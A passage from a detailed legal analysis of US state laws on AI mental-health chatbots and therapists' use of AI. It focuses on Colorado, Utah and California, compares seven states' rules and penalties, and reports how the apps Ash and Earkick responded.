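A licensed therapist who breaks these rules faces discipline and a fine of up to $5,000 per violation, according to the final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1195* (2026). On 6 May, the Senate committee voted to treat a breach of the synchronous rule as a deceptive trade practice, which carries a maximum penalty of $20,000. Senator Judy Amabile, one of the bill's sponsors, removed that clause two days later through the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2026).

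### Consent and the notice at first contact

A therapist needs a client's written consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session, under much the same conditions as in Illinois. The therapist may not deny services to a client who refuses consent or later withdraws it.

The client has to consent only once, unless the purpose or manner of use "materially changes". If a clinic adopted the software to write notes and later wanted to train a model on the recordings, it would probably have to ask again. Therapists who were already transcribing sessions with AI before 12 August also need consent from their existing clients to continue.

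Unlike Illinois's rule, Colorado's applies only when AI does the recording or transcribing. A therapist who makes an ordinary recording and has a person type it up could apparently use AI to summarise the transcript without the client's consent, although privacy law would still apply.

Therapists must also tell each client in writing, at their first contact, what the act forbids therapists to do with AI. This duty applies even to therapists who never use AI. It doesn't require those who do to say which tools they use, although the consent rule covers transcription. The original version of a companion bill, HB26-1139, would have required therapists to name each AI system they used, explain its purpose and give the address of a website describing it.

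### Three claims that companies may not make

The act's other main section belongs to the Colorado Consumer Protection Act and applies to any person or company. It prohibits using "any term, letter, or phrase" in an AI system's advertising, interface or outputs to claim:

- that a therapist with a Colorado credential provides or endorses the system's output, or that the output is equivalent to such a therapist's services
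- that the system provides psychotherapy
- that users' data has privacy protection comparable to therapist-client confidentiality.

The endorsement rule seems to apply even to true statements. If a Denver psychologist has approved an app's replies, advertising that fact still implies that a licensed therapist endorses the output. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover an endorsement from a psychologist licensed only in California, or from a psychiatrist, because neither holds a credential under the Colorado statute that the act cites.

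The act forbids claims to provide psychotherapy, but not claims to improve someone's condition. An app that advertises itself as "your AI therapist" therefore almost certainly breaks the law, while one that promises to "reduce symptoms of depression" may not. Nevada's ban on claims is stricter on this point.

Colorado is stricter than Nevada about how a chatbot describes itself, because Colorado's rule on outputs doesn't mention knowledge. A company could still argue that it didn't "use" a phrase that its model produced unprompted, and the act doesn't settle the point.

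The confidentiality rule that the House passed would have prevented a company from describing users' data as confidential at all, even if the company encrypted the data and never sold it. The enacted rule prohibits only descriptions that would lead a "reasonable user" to believe that the data had protection comparable to a therapist's records. A company may therefore describe its encryption, but it may not tell users that talking to its chatbot is as private as talking to a therapist.

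According to the fiscal note, the maximum civil penalty is $20,000 per violation, higher than the maximum in Nevada, Illinois or Vermont. The official summary calls a violation a deceptive trade practice, a label that isn't in the new section but presumably comes from the consumer act. The section also doesn't mention lawsuits by users, whose right to sue would depend on the rest of that act.

### The exempt wellness tools

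The act exempts 17 named kinds of tool, plus "other wellness tools". The list includes self-help, coaching, journaling, guided meditation, mood monitoring, breathing exercises, therapeutic homework, session summaries and safety planning. To qualify, a product must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, and must "clearly and conspicuously" disclose that it isn't a substitute for clinical care.

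Some of the named tools are hard to reconcile with the first condition. Homework a therapist sets for a client with depression is normally part of the treatment, and safety planning is a technique for helping people at risk of suicide. A company could argue that its software only supports treatment by a human. If a court rejected that argument, the exemption for these tools would cover very little.

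Software that writes session summaries often transcribes the session first, which requires consent. But under the act, the whole section on therapists "does not apply" to a therapist who uses an exempt tool. Taken literally, this would let a therapist use transcription software without asking the client if the software also wrote summaries and met the two conditions. A court would probably avoid that reading, because it would defeat much of the consent rule.

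The consumer section has the same exemption, so an exempt product may not have to follow the rules on claims either. A journaling app could disclose that it is no substitute for clinical care and still tell users that their entries are as private as a therapist's notes. The state might then have to rely on general law against deceptive advertising, even though the act prohibits that claim.

### What the FDA exemption leaves

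A second exemption covers products that the FDA has authorised, approved or cleared to deliver behavioural health interventions. It also covers products to which the agency has granted "enforcement discretion", meaning it has chosen not to enforce its medical device requirements, usually because the risk is low. But these products must meet the same two conditions as the wellness tools, including the ban on diagnosing or treating mental health disorders.

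That condition excludes the products for which an FDA exemption would matter most. Companies generally seek clearance for a mental health product so that they can market it as a treatment for a disorder, and a chatbot that the FDA has cleared to treat depression can't qualify. The exemption could still cover low-risk coping-skills apps under enforcement discretion, as well as software that uses behavioural techniques to help people manage a physical condition, such as diabetes or irritable bowel syndrome.

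The condition may be deliberate. It was already in the version of the bill that the Colorado House passed in April, where it applied to both wellness tools and FDA-approved technology. When senators rewrote the exemption in May, they gave FDA-approved technology a separate paragraph and repeated the condition there.

A person in Colorado may use a cleared depression chatbot alone, and its maker may sell it if it avoids the three forbidden claims. Oddly, a psychologist who makes the same chatbot part of a client's treatment may be violating the law by letting AI communicate therapeutically without the psychologist taking part. Recommending the chatbot is less risky, but the exemption refers to a therapist who "uses or recommends" a product, which suggests that its drafters thought a recommendation might otherwise be a violation. Vermont expressly lets professionals recommend FDA-cleared products.

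### How the service ban disappeared

The Colorado bill introduced on 11 February made it unlawful to offer psychotherapy to the public unless a regulated professional conducted it. KUNC's *As artificial intelligence enters Colorado's medical system, state lawmakers propose some guardrails* (2026) reported this provision in March, after the House health committee approved the bill 13–0.

On 13 April, Representative Gretchen Rydin rewrote much of the bill through the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2026). It kept the service ban but moved it from the licensing law to the consumer law. It also added a rule that "an artificial intelligence system must not provide" psychotherapy unless a therapist took part in real time. The House passed this version 62–0 on 16 April.

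| | As introduced, February | As the House passed it, April | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering psychotherapy without a regulated professional | Banned in licensing law | Banned in consumer law | No ban in the act |
| AI in therapeutic communication | Banned | Allowed with the therapist taking part in real time | Same, with a definition of "synchronous" |
| AI that detects emotions | Banned | No specific ban | No specific ban |
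| Therapist's responsibility | All interactions, outputs and data use | Reviewing outputs | Reviewing outputs |
| Claims about confidentiality | All banned | All banned | Banned if they suggest therapist-like protection |
| Notice at first contact | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Exemption for religious ministry and peer support | Yes | No | No |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) removed both the service ban and the rule on AI systems on 6 May. Amabile introduced the amendment, and the Senate health committee adopted it without objection about a minute later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1195* (2026), which covers the hearing, gives no reason for the change.

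One possible reason is that senators thought the older licensing law made the ban unnecessary. Another is that Rydin's version had become hard to apply. It required therapists to conduct psychotherapy "in accordance with this section", but the rules for therapists were now in another section. It had also lost the exemption for religious ministers and peer supporters, who might have faced consumer penalties if someone considered their work psychotherapy. Senators may also have been wary of free speech claims, given the Supreme Court challenge to Colorado's conversion therapy law.

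The committee replaced the service ban with a clause about faulty software. Under this clause, the consumer section doesn't make therapists liable for defects attributable to an AI system's developer or deployer. The clause doesn't stop a client from suing a therapist for negligence under other law.

No witness at either committee hearing testified against the bill. Associations of psychologists, counsellors and social workers supported it. The Colorado Behavioral Healthcare Council asked for amendments at both hearings. Three representatives of SonderMind, a company that connects clients with therapists, also wanted changes, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1195* (2026) for the House hearing. The exemptions added later for homework, progress tracking and session summaries would suit such a company, but it isn't clear who requested them.

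The Senate committee approved the amended bill 5–2, and the full Senate passed it 33–2 on 11 May. The next day, the House accepted the Senate's changes 62–2 and passed the final bill 64–0.

Supporters kept describing the bill as though it still contained the service ban. Senator Kyle Mullica, another sponsor, told colleagues that for anyone receiving therapy in Colorado, "a chatbot or artificial intelligence isn't providing that therapy", as Wilson (2026) reports in *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year*. Rydin says in Digital Health Insights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026) that the law requires "all clinical treatment and psychotherapy to be administered by a licensed, human provider". The act imposes such limits on therapists, but not on companies that employ no therapists.

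The final fiscal note, dated 13 July, also contains the error, although it is supposed to describe the enacted version. Colorado Legislative Council Staff wrote in it that the bill "makes it unlawful to provide or advertise psychotherapy services without proper licensure". These accounts may help explain why Colorado appears on lists of states that ban AI therapy chatbots.

### Whether older law already bans AI therapy

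Colorado already restricted unlicensed therapy before 2026. Section 12-245-228 of the Colorado Revised Statutes penalises "any person" who practises, or offers to practise, as a psychotherapist without an active licence, registration or certification. The offence is a class 2 misdemeanour, and the offender can't sue to recover fees for the unlawful services.

"Any person" can probably include a company. The introduced version of HB26-1195 used the state's general definition of "person", which the bill's official summary explained as an "individual, corporation, or entity". A company that sold sessions with unregistered human therapists could therefore be breaking the law.

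The case against a chatbot company is weaker. The prosecutor would have to show that the company practised "as" a psychotherapist, and Colorado defines psychotherapy as taking place "in a professional relationship". Nightly conversations that follow a course of treatment look like a planned intervention, but a company could deny that software has a professional relationship with anyone. Courts must also read the definition in its "narrowest sense", so that it regulates only people who "clearly fall within" it. They also tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

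The history of HB26-1195 could support either side. The state could argue that senators removed the service ban because it repeated existing law, and a company could reply that legislators considered banning its product and decided against it. The older statute might support a prosecution, but a clear ban on AI therapy would be a much firmer basis for one.

### HB26-1139 and insurance

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), as introduced by Representatives Junie Joseph and Lieder, would have treated a company as practising psychotherapy without authority if its AI delivered psychotherapy without a regulated professional's oversight. It would have allowed AI psychotherapy with that oversight, which made it in one respect more permissive than the service ban in HB26-1195. Through a drafting error, the operative text referred to oversight by someone who was "not" licensed,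 the opposite of what the bill's summary described.

The bill had separate rules for a "mental health companion chatbot", meaning one that sustains a personal relationship with users, holds conversations like those with a therapist, and appears able to treat or help manage mental health conditions. The company would have had to:

- tell users at the start, and at least every 30 minutes, that they were talking to an unlicensed AI
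- refer suicidal users to crisis services
- keep identifiable mental health data private
- report each year how often the chatbot had detected suicidal thoughts.

A company that broke the rules on notices, crisis referrals or data would also have been practising psychotherapy without authority.

Polis also signed HB26-1139 into law on 2 June, one day before he signed HB26-1195. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1139* (2026) describes the enacted version as an insurance measure. From 1 January 2027, the law regulates how insurers use AI to decide whether to cover treatment. The description does not mention rules for companion chatbots, but legislators put some similar rules into HB26-1263, a separate chatbot bill. Wilson reports that this bill requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders to minors that they are talking to a chatbot.

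HB26-1139 kept a ban on insurance coverage for psychotherapy conducted by AI. This could affect the market for AI therapy more than the advertising rules, since a company that avoids the forbidden claims may still offer its chatbot but can't expect insurers to pay for it as psychotherapy. The ban may apply even to a chatbot that the FDA has cleared to treat depression.

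## Utah and California: states without a ban

Utah regulated AI therapy before any of the seven states did. Governor Spencer Cox signed House Bill 452 in late March 2025 (Gluck, 2025, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*). The law took effect on 7 May, about a month before Nevada's governor signed AB 406. Companies may offer therapy chatbots in Utah with no clinician involved if they follow rules on disclosure, data and advertising. California's legislature passed a much stricter bill in 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

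### What Utah counts as a mental health chatbot

Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a product is a mental health chatbot only if it uses generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. In addition, either its supplier must represent that it can provide therapy or help users manage or treat mental health conditions, or a reasonable person would have to believe that it can.

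Because of the reasonable-person test, a company can't avoid the law just by calling its app a wellness product. The test might cover a general-purpose chatbot, since many reasonable people believe ChatGPT can help them manage anxiety. The chatbot's operator could reply that most of its conversations are nothing like therapy, and the act doesn't settle the point.

The definition leaves out software that only provides scripted material, such as guided meditations, and software that only matches people with human therapists. A meditation app that adds an open-ended chat feature could therefore come under the law.

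### Disclosure, data and advertising

A mental health chatbot must clearly disclose that it is AI and not a human before a user can reach its features, at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. Someone who opens the app every night may therefore see the notice only once. The notice doesn't have to mention that no licensed professional is involved.

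Cox signed a second disclosure law, SB 226, around the same time. According to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025), SB 226 narrowed a 2024 requirement for AI chatbots to "high risk" interactions, which include mental health care. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored SB 226 and was HB 452's Senate sponsor, said the 2024 law had been too broad.

HB 452 forbids a supplier to sell a user's health information, or anything the user types into the chatbot, to a third party or to share it with one. The supplier may still give health information to a health care provider who requests it with the user's consent, or to a health plan at the user's request. It may also give a contractor the information needed to make the chatbot work, if both companies follow the federal HIPAA privacy and security rules.

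The contractor exception matters because a company that rents its AI model from another firm usually has to send that firm every message. Read literally, the exception doesn't cover a message about the weather, which isn't health information. A court would probably read the exception more broadly, since the act defines health information as anything relating to a person's health or condition. The ban on sharing doesn't stop a company from training its own model on users' conversations.

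A chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business tie. The supplier may not use what someone has typed to choose the product or tailor the advertisement. If a user complains of insomnia, for example, the supplier can't use that to advertise sleeping aids. But the supplier may use the conversation to decide when to promote the chatbot itself, so it could offer a paid upgrade to someone who sounds distressed.

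None of these advertising rules stops a chatbot from recommending a licensed professional, even by name. Read literally, the rules would let a therapist pay for recommendations without the chatbot disclosing the payment, although other consumer law might forbid it.

The state's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation, half of Tennessee's maximum and a sixth of Nevada's. It can also go to court, where a judge may order the supplier to stop the violation, give up the money it made and repay injured customers. Each violation of such an order can cost the supplier another $5,000. Moen notes that users have no right to sue under the chapter. His October 2026 tracker lists the same disclosure rule and fine as the original act, so legislators probably haven't changed the main terms.

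### The defence for companies with a safety policy

HB 452 gives companies that run therapy chatbots a defence against claims that they are practising without a licence, but it doesn't say whether they are. The defence applies to administrative and civil cases under two subsections of Utah's general licensing law that cover unlawful conduct, such as unlicensed practice, and unprofessional conduct. A company can use the defence only if it filed a written safety policy with the state and was following that policy at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records of the AI models and training data it used, how it handled users' data and what it did to make the chatbot accurate and safe.

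The policy must state what the chatbot is for and what it can and can't do. It must also describe how the company, among other things:

- involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot
- tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards
- identifies foreseeable harms and lets users report harmful conversations
- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm
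- reviews safety, accuracy and efficacy regularly and objectively
- puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit.

The testing requirement is the most demanding. Tests must ensure that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. Human therapy sometimes harms patients too, so a company would first need to know how often that happens among comparable patients. The act doesn't specify a measure of harm or a type of study.

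The law also doesn't require the state to approve a policy, only to provide a way to file one. The company may carry out the safety reviews itself. A weak policy could therefore stay on file until someone brought a case and the company had to defend it. The bill's introductory summary calls the arrangement a "rebuttable presumption", which would normally require the state to disprove the company's case. But the operative text creates an affirmative defence, so the company must prove that it qualifies.

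The defence doesn't cover criminal charges, users' negligence claims, or breaches of the disclosure, data and advertising rules. A company may still offer its chatbot without filing a policy, but it would not have this defence if the state accused it of practising without a licence.

HB 452 doesn't limit therapists' own use of AI. Utah's Office of AI Policy, which the state created in 2024, has instead issued a 54-page letter on best practices for therapists, according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. A Utah psychologist can ask a client to use a chatbot between appointments without breaking HB 452, although ordinary professional duties still apply.

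### What California's SB 903 would have done

California's SB 903 takes its name, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, from Illinois's law. Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2026 as a service ban. His office said it would stop anyone from offering therapy unless a licensed professional was responsible for the care, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

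Legislators then weakened the bill. April's amendments replaced the penalties with enforcement by licensing boards, according to the official summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 903*. The Senate floor analysis, published as the California Legislature's *SB 903*, still described a service ban, and the Senate passed the bill 39–0 in May. The final version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903*, no longer contained an express service ban.

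It came close to one by another route. Anyone who provided or facilitated psychotherapy could generally use AI only for administrative or supplementary support. Unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the work, AI could not:

- make therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- generate recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans
- detect emotions or mental states
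- screen people or judge how urgently they needed therapy.

The communication rule exempted HIPAA-compliant products that the FDA had approved or cleared for that use. An app that holds nightly conversations to treat depression would have needed FDA clearance or a professional to approve its responses. The bill defined psychotherapy services as diagnosing or treating a disorder and omitted Illinois's broader word "improve", so the app's maker might have argued that the app offered only general support.

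SB 903 also had a claims ban, but only for companion chatbots. Companies could not advertise psychotherapy delivered through one, or claim that it was a therapist.

The bill required therapists to get a client's consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session. Unlike Illinois's law, it accepted spoken consent if someone documented it. It also protected therapists whose employers made them use software that broke the rules, and held the employer responsible for deploying the software lawfully. No other AI therapy bill or law in the seven states dealt as directly with therapists who have no say in which software their clinic buys.

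Enforcement against app companies was a weak point. Health licensing boards could have sought injunctions, but the final text set no fine of its own, and those boards mainly deal with people who hold licences.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

The bill's sponsors were the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, the California Behavioral Health Association and a health care workers' union. Joy Alafia, who leads the family therapists' association, argued in a statement from Senator Steve Padilla's office that AI can miss emotional cues, worsen psychotic episodes or merely validate a client. Padilla said that AI "cannot be the professional itself", according to his office. As in Illinois and Nevada, several of the groups behind the bill represent people whose work it would have protected.

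The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses counsellors, social workers and family therapists, was more cautious. Its *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists its position on the July version as "support if amended". The California Hospital Association's *2026 Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Outcomes* (2026) records that the hospitals opposed the bill unless legislators changed it. The Assembly passed the bill 74–1 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 40–0 the next day.

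California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903 on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*. Both chambers had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but GovBuddy notes that overrides are rare.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Governor Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening decisions, and invited further work on protecting professional judgement.

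The bill let AI give someone a standard questionnaire, score it and send the result to a professional, but required a professional's approval before AI could use the score to decide how urgently the person needed care. A clinic using software to sort a hundred new patients into urgent and routine cases would have needed a professional to approve each decision. This objection concerns clinics far more than therapy apps, so a narrower bill covering only apps might avoid it.

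### California rules that still apply

Section 4999.9 of California's Business and Professions Code already prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional provides their care or advice (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 903 (Padilla)*, 2026). The rule covers the chatbot's own wording as well as its advertising. A chatbot would break it by introducing itself as a licensed psychologist, but probably not by treating depression while stating plainly that it is unlicensed software.

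The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) reported that chatbots claiming to be licensed doctors and psychologists remained a concern despite recent legislation, including the claims ban.

California also forbids unlicensed people to practise psychotherapy, but as in Colorado, a prosecutor would have to show that the company behind a chatbot was practising it. Clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must disclose this and explain how to reach a human. Separate laws cover companion chatbots. One of them, a 2026 act, requires independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

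Newsom signed AB 1979 in the same session. Nonalgorithmic says it requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. The bill also applies California's medical confidentiality law to health care chatbots and bars AI from independently performing functions the state reserves for licensed professionals. If that last rule binds app companies as well as health facilities, California may be closer to a service ban than the veto suggests.

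### How the two approaches compare with a ban

Utah's notice helps people who don't realise they are talking to a chatbot more than people who know but trust it too much. Only companies that want the legal defence must ensure users understand the chatbot's limitations. California's claims ban forbids creating a false impression but doesn't require a notice. Illinois's ban doesn't require one from chatbots either, because it prohibits the therapy product. Illinois residents who use a general-purpose chatbot instead get no warning under that act.

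Utah doesn't require companies to prove that a chatbot is safe before launching it. The defence encourages them to test their products, but the state may never look at the results. California's claims ban doesn't require proof of safety either. SB 903 would have been much stricter, requiring FDA clearance for any chatbot that talked to clients without a professional's approval. Rhode Island also accepts FDA clearance. In Illinois, an AI therapist is unlawful even if there is strong evidence that it is safe, so a company gains nothing there by showing that its chatbot is safer than a competitor's.

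If a Utah chatbot tells a suicidal user something dangerous, its maker hasn't necessarily broken HB 452's rules on disclosure, data or advertising, because none of them concerns the quality of its answers. If the company has followed an adequate safety policy, it also has a defence against a civil claim that it practised without a licence. The user can still sue for negligence, but would have to show that the company was careless and that the answer caused the harm. Under a ban, offering the therapy is itself a violation, so the state doesn't have to wait for a bad answer or prove that anyone was hurt. Only some of the bans let users sue, however, so compensation isn't guaranteed. A ban may also leave people who would have benefited from the chatbot with no treatment at all.

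In California, ordinary professional duties and liability rules still determine who is responsible when a clinician relies on AI. Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding clinical software. According to Nonalgorithmic, the bill would also have limited a legal defence that blames a clinician for not overriding the software. A therapist whose employer insists on a flawed tool is therefore protected by neither AB 2575 nor SB 903.

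## Which products the seven laws reach, and how they have been enforced

A company that sells a chatbot as a therapist risks breaking all seven laws. The laws differ more in how they treat apps that avoid the word "therapist", general-purpose chatbots that depressed users consult, and software that human therapists assign to clients.

### Four products in seven states

The table below applies each law to four imaginary products. It is a reading of the laws' wording, and a court could disagree with it.

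- **AI therapist:** a company advertises an app under this name. The app holds nightly conversations to treat depression and chooses exercises for the user, with no clinician involved.
- **Wellness coach:** the same company sells the same software under a new name. A notice on every screen explains that the app isn't therapy or a substitute for clinical care.
- **General-purpose chatbot:** a user describes their depression to a chatbot such as ChatGPT and asks for help.
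- **Between-sessions tool:** a psychologist licensed in the state assigns this software to a client, who consents in writing. It follows the psychologist's treatment plan, but AI writes the messages and answers the client's replies. The psychologist reads them before the next session.

The FDA has not cleared any of the four. Cells read "probably" or "unclear" where the quoted words make the answer doubtful.

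| State | AI therapist | Wellness coach | General-purpose chatbot | Between-sessions tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Unlawful: both the claim and the product | Probably unlawful: the programming is the same, but the maker may argue "self-help" | Probably lawful: not "specifically programmed" for therapy | Probably unlawful: used "in connection with" direct care |
| Illinois | Unlawful: no licensed professional conducts the therapy | Probably unlawful: it still treats depression, but may be "self-help materials" | Probably lawful: it has many purposes, though "improve" is broad | Unlawful: AI may not communicate therapeutically |
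| Tennessee | Probably unlawful: "therapist" may not mean "qualified mental health professional" | Lawful: no forbidden claim | Lawful unless someone advertises it as a professional | Lawful: no limit on clinicians |
| Maine | Unlawful: no licensed professional provides the therapy | Probably unlawful: the maker may dispute that it is "therapy" | Probably lawful: a general tool may not be "therapy" | Unlawful: AI may not communicate therapeutically |
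| Vermont | Unlawful: no professional provides the service | Probably unlawful: the maker may deny making "therapeutic decisions" | Probably lawful: its help may not be "clinical" | Unclear: the psychologist "reviews and approves" too late |
| Colorado | Unlawful: the claim, not the service | Probably lawful, unless it implies that it is "equivalent to" a therapist | Lawful unless its replies make a forbidden claim | Probably unlawful: not "synchronous", but may be "therapeutic homework" |
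| Rhode Island | Unlawful: no licensed professional conducts the therapy | Probably unlawful: it still treats depression, but may be "self-help materials" | Probably lawful: not clearly provided to "diagnose or treat" | Probably lawful: within an "established relationship" |

In Tennessee and Colorado, the AI therapist's maker could probably comply by changing what the app and its advertising say, although Colorado's older licensing law might still apply. In Nevada, the company would also have to change the software. The state's social work association, NASW-NV, lists chatbots that pose as therapists and apps that offer diagnoses or treatment plans among the products it considers illegal.

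The wellness coach is probably unlawful in five states because it still runs a course of treatment. Its notice doesn't make it self-help material in Illinois or Rhode Island. Colorado's exemption for coaching tools doesn't cover the coach because it treats depression, but the coach doesn't need the exemption if it makes no forbidden claim. The company would have to watch the chatbot's replies, since telling a user "this works just like seeing a therapist" could break the law.

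If the company also rewrote the software to offer encouragement and breathing exercises instead of treating depression, it would have a good defence in Rhode Island. It would still be at risk in Illinois because that state's law includes the word "improve". Nevada would probably allow the new version, unless the exercises counted as something only a licensed person could provide.

### Who is liable for a therapist's tool

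In Illinois, Maine and Colorado, the rule against the between-sessions tool's conversations applies to the therapist, in this case the psychologist. The service bans in Illinois, Maine, Vermont and Rhode Island apply to anyone who offers therapy "to the public", so a company that sells its software only to clinics could argue that it offers nothing to the public and that the psychologist provides the therapy. If that argument succeeded, Illinois could penalize the psychologist but not the company that designed the tool.

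Nevada's law restricts the company more. It bans making a therapy system "available for use by a person in this State", wording that seems to include a psychologist's client. The law's exception for clinicians' software covers only administrative support.

In Colorado, even a truthful message such as "Dr Lee chose this exercise for you" could break the claims ban, because it suggests that a licensed psychologist endorsed the output.

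A simpler tool would avoid most of these problems. Software that only reminds clients about appointments is lawful in all seven states. Colorado lets therapists use AI for mood scales, so an automated text that asks a client to rate their mood from one to ten is also fairly safe there, provided the software doesn't offer comfort in response to a low rating. In Illinois, even the question might count as therapeutic communication, which includes interactions meant to understand a client's emotions.

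Rhode Island's entry is less certain than most. Orrick's *Rhode Island*, a law firm's summary, describes the state as banning AI from any therapeutic communication with clients and from detecting emotions. Neither ban appears in the enacted text, so the summary may be based on an earlier version of the bill. A psychologist who wants to use AI for either purpose in Rhode Island should still get legal advice.

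### Why the wording matters so much

How a company describes its product matters in Tennessee and Colorado because the new rules for companies there cover only claims. It also matters in the states with service bans, because their definitions of therapy depend on a service's purpose, and advertising is the easiest evidence of that purpose. If a company promises that its app treats depression, the state needs little more evidence, but a regulator who suspects that a "wellness coach" provides therapy has to study its conversations.

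A regulator could do that by opening an account, describing symptoms of depression and recording what the app does over several weeks. If the app assessed the symptoms, set goals and changed the exercises when they failed, its name would matter much less. In Nevada, the app's hidden instructions would be even better evidence, since they would show what the company had programmed it to do. Renaming a product therefore makes a violation harder to detect and prove in these states, but doesn't necessarily make the product lawful.

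General-purpose chatbots benefit most from the laws' focus on a product's purpose. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 said that ChatGPT had nearly half of the American chatbot market (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity. Those teenagers may also use it for emotional support, but the figure would help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT isn't a service provided to treat anyone.

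Some lawmakers suggested that their bills would reach further. The Rhode Island General Assembly said in a release that its bill would prevent companies from using companion models as an alternative to licensed therapists, and Maine House Democrats had said much the same about their bill and ChatGPT. But Rhode Island's ban would cover a companion offered as therapy, and probably not one offered as a friend.

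A general-purpose chatbot could fall under the service bans if its operator began advertising daily treatment sessions for depression, even if its conversations with users did not change.

### What Ash and Earkick did

The makers of Ash and Earkick, two mental health chatbots, responded differently to the first laws. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) reported that Ash had blocked users in Illinois. People who downloaded the app there saw a message asking them to email their legislators. According to the message, "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash but left other, unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

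Ash's complaint is partly right, because Illinois does seem to ban a purpose-built app while leaving general-purpose chatbots alone. But the message also suggested that legislators had meant to regulate the general-purpose ones and covered Ash by mistake. The Illinois General Assembly wrote that the act was meant to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". An app built for mental health fits that description at least as well as ChatGPT does.

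Before the governor signed the bill, Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, said it would cut off about 1,500 people in Illinois. The block shows that the law can change what people can use without the state fining anyone. Some of the blocked users may have switched to a general-purpose chatbot that the ban doesn't cover.

Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed available in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told Shastri that much about the law was still "very muddy". In late September 2025, the company changed its website's description of the panda from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care".

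Earkick at first avoided calling its panda a therapist. When users began using the word in reviews, the company adopted it so that the app would appear in searches. A ban on such claims takes away that commercial advantage even if the software stays the same.

The new description makes a clear difference in Nevada, which bars companies from calling their AI a "counselor", among other titles. "Chatbot for self care" doesn't use a forbidden title or promise professional care. The old phrase would also have been risky under the later laws in Tennessee and Colorado, because both states license counselors. The new one is probably lawful in both.

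Stephan's statement that Earkick was "not diagnosing" is less decisive in Illinois, where the law also covers services that treat or improve mental health. A self-care chatbot is presumably meant to improve it. Earkick's best argument is that it offers self-help and doesn't purport to offer therapy. That argument is stronger because the panda encourages users to look for a therapist if their mental health gets worse.

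Shastri also found that other companies, unnamed in the article, were making no changes while they waited for the law to become clearer. All these responses date from 2025, when only the Nevada and Illinois laws were in force. The five later laws may have led companies to block more states or rewrite more advertisements. A national company can satisfy Tennessee, and probably Colorado, by changing its wording once for all users. Under the service bans, it must block users, change what the software does or risk a penalty.

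### Enforcers, penalties and lawsuits by users

The next table covers cases against companies. Therapists who break the limits on their use of AI mostly answer to their licensing boards, although Illinois can also fine them.

| State | Who can act against a company | Maximum civil penalty per violation | Can users sue under the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | $15,000 | No |
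| Illinois | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | $10,000 | No |
| Tennessee | Attorney general | $5,000 | Yes, but damages require a loss of money or property |
| Maine | Attorney general | Probably $1,000 | Probably |
| Vermont | Attorney general | $10,000 | Yes |
| Colorado | Attorney general | $20,000 | Unclear: depends on the state's consumer protection act |
| Rhode Island | Executive Office of Health and Human Services, which can investigate | None stated | Not expressly |

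The strictest bans don't carry the largest penalties. Colorado has the highest maximum penalty, although its law has no service ban. Rhode Island bans the service without stating a fine, but Orrick thinks a violation could probably lead to an injunction or the loss of a licence. Only the injunction would affect an app company, since it has no licence to lose.

The total penalty also depends on what counts as one violation. If Illinois treated Ash's whole service as a single violation, the maximum would be $10,000. If it counted each of the 1,500 people Slingshot AI mentioned as a separate violation, the maximum would be $15 million. A large company could treat $10,000 as a business expense, but a $15 million penalty could close a small company.

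Private lawsuits could matter more than fines in some states. Lawyers writing on LexBlog think Tennessee's short law could have significant consequences because users can sue under it. The law's limits on damages make such consequences less likely for free apps. Users who sue under Vermont's law have the advantage of not needing to show that the company lied about what its chatbot was.

The choice of enforcer may affect which cases a state brings. Illinois's department already investigates unlicensed practitioners, so its staff should be able to recognise a course of treatment. An attorney general's office is more likely to have sued a large technology company. An attorney general who enforces one of the new laws could also add a claim under it to a broader consumer protection case.

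### Enforcement of the new laws

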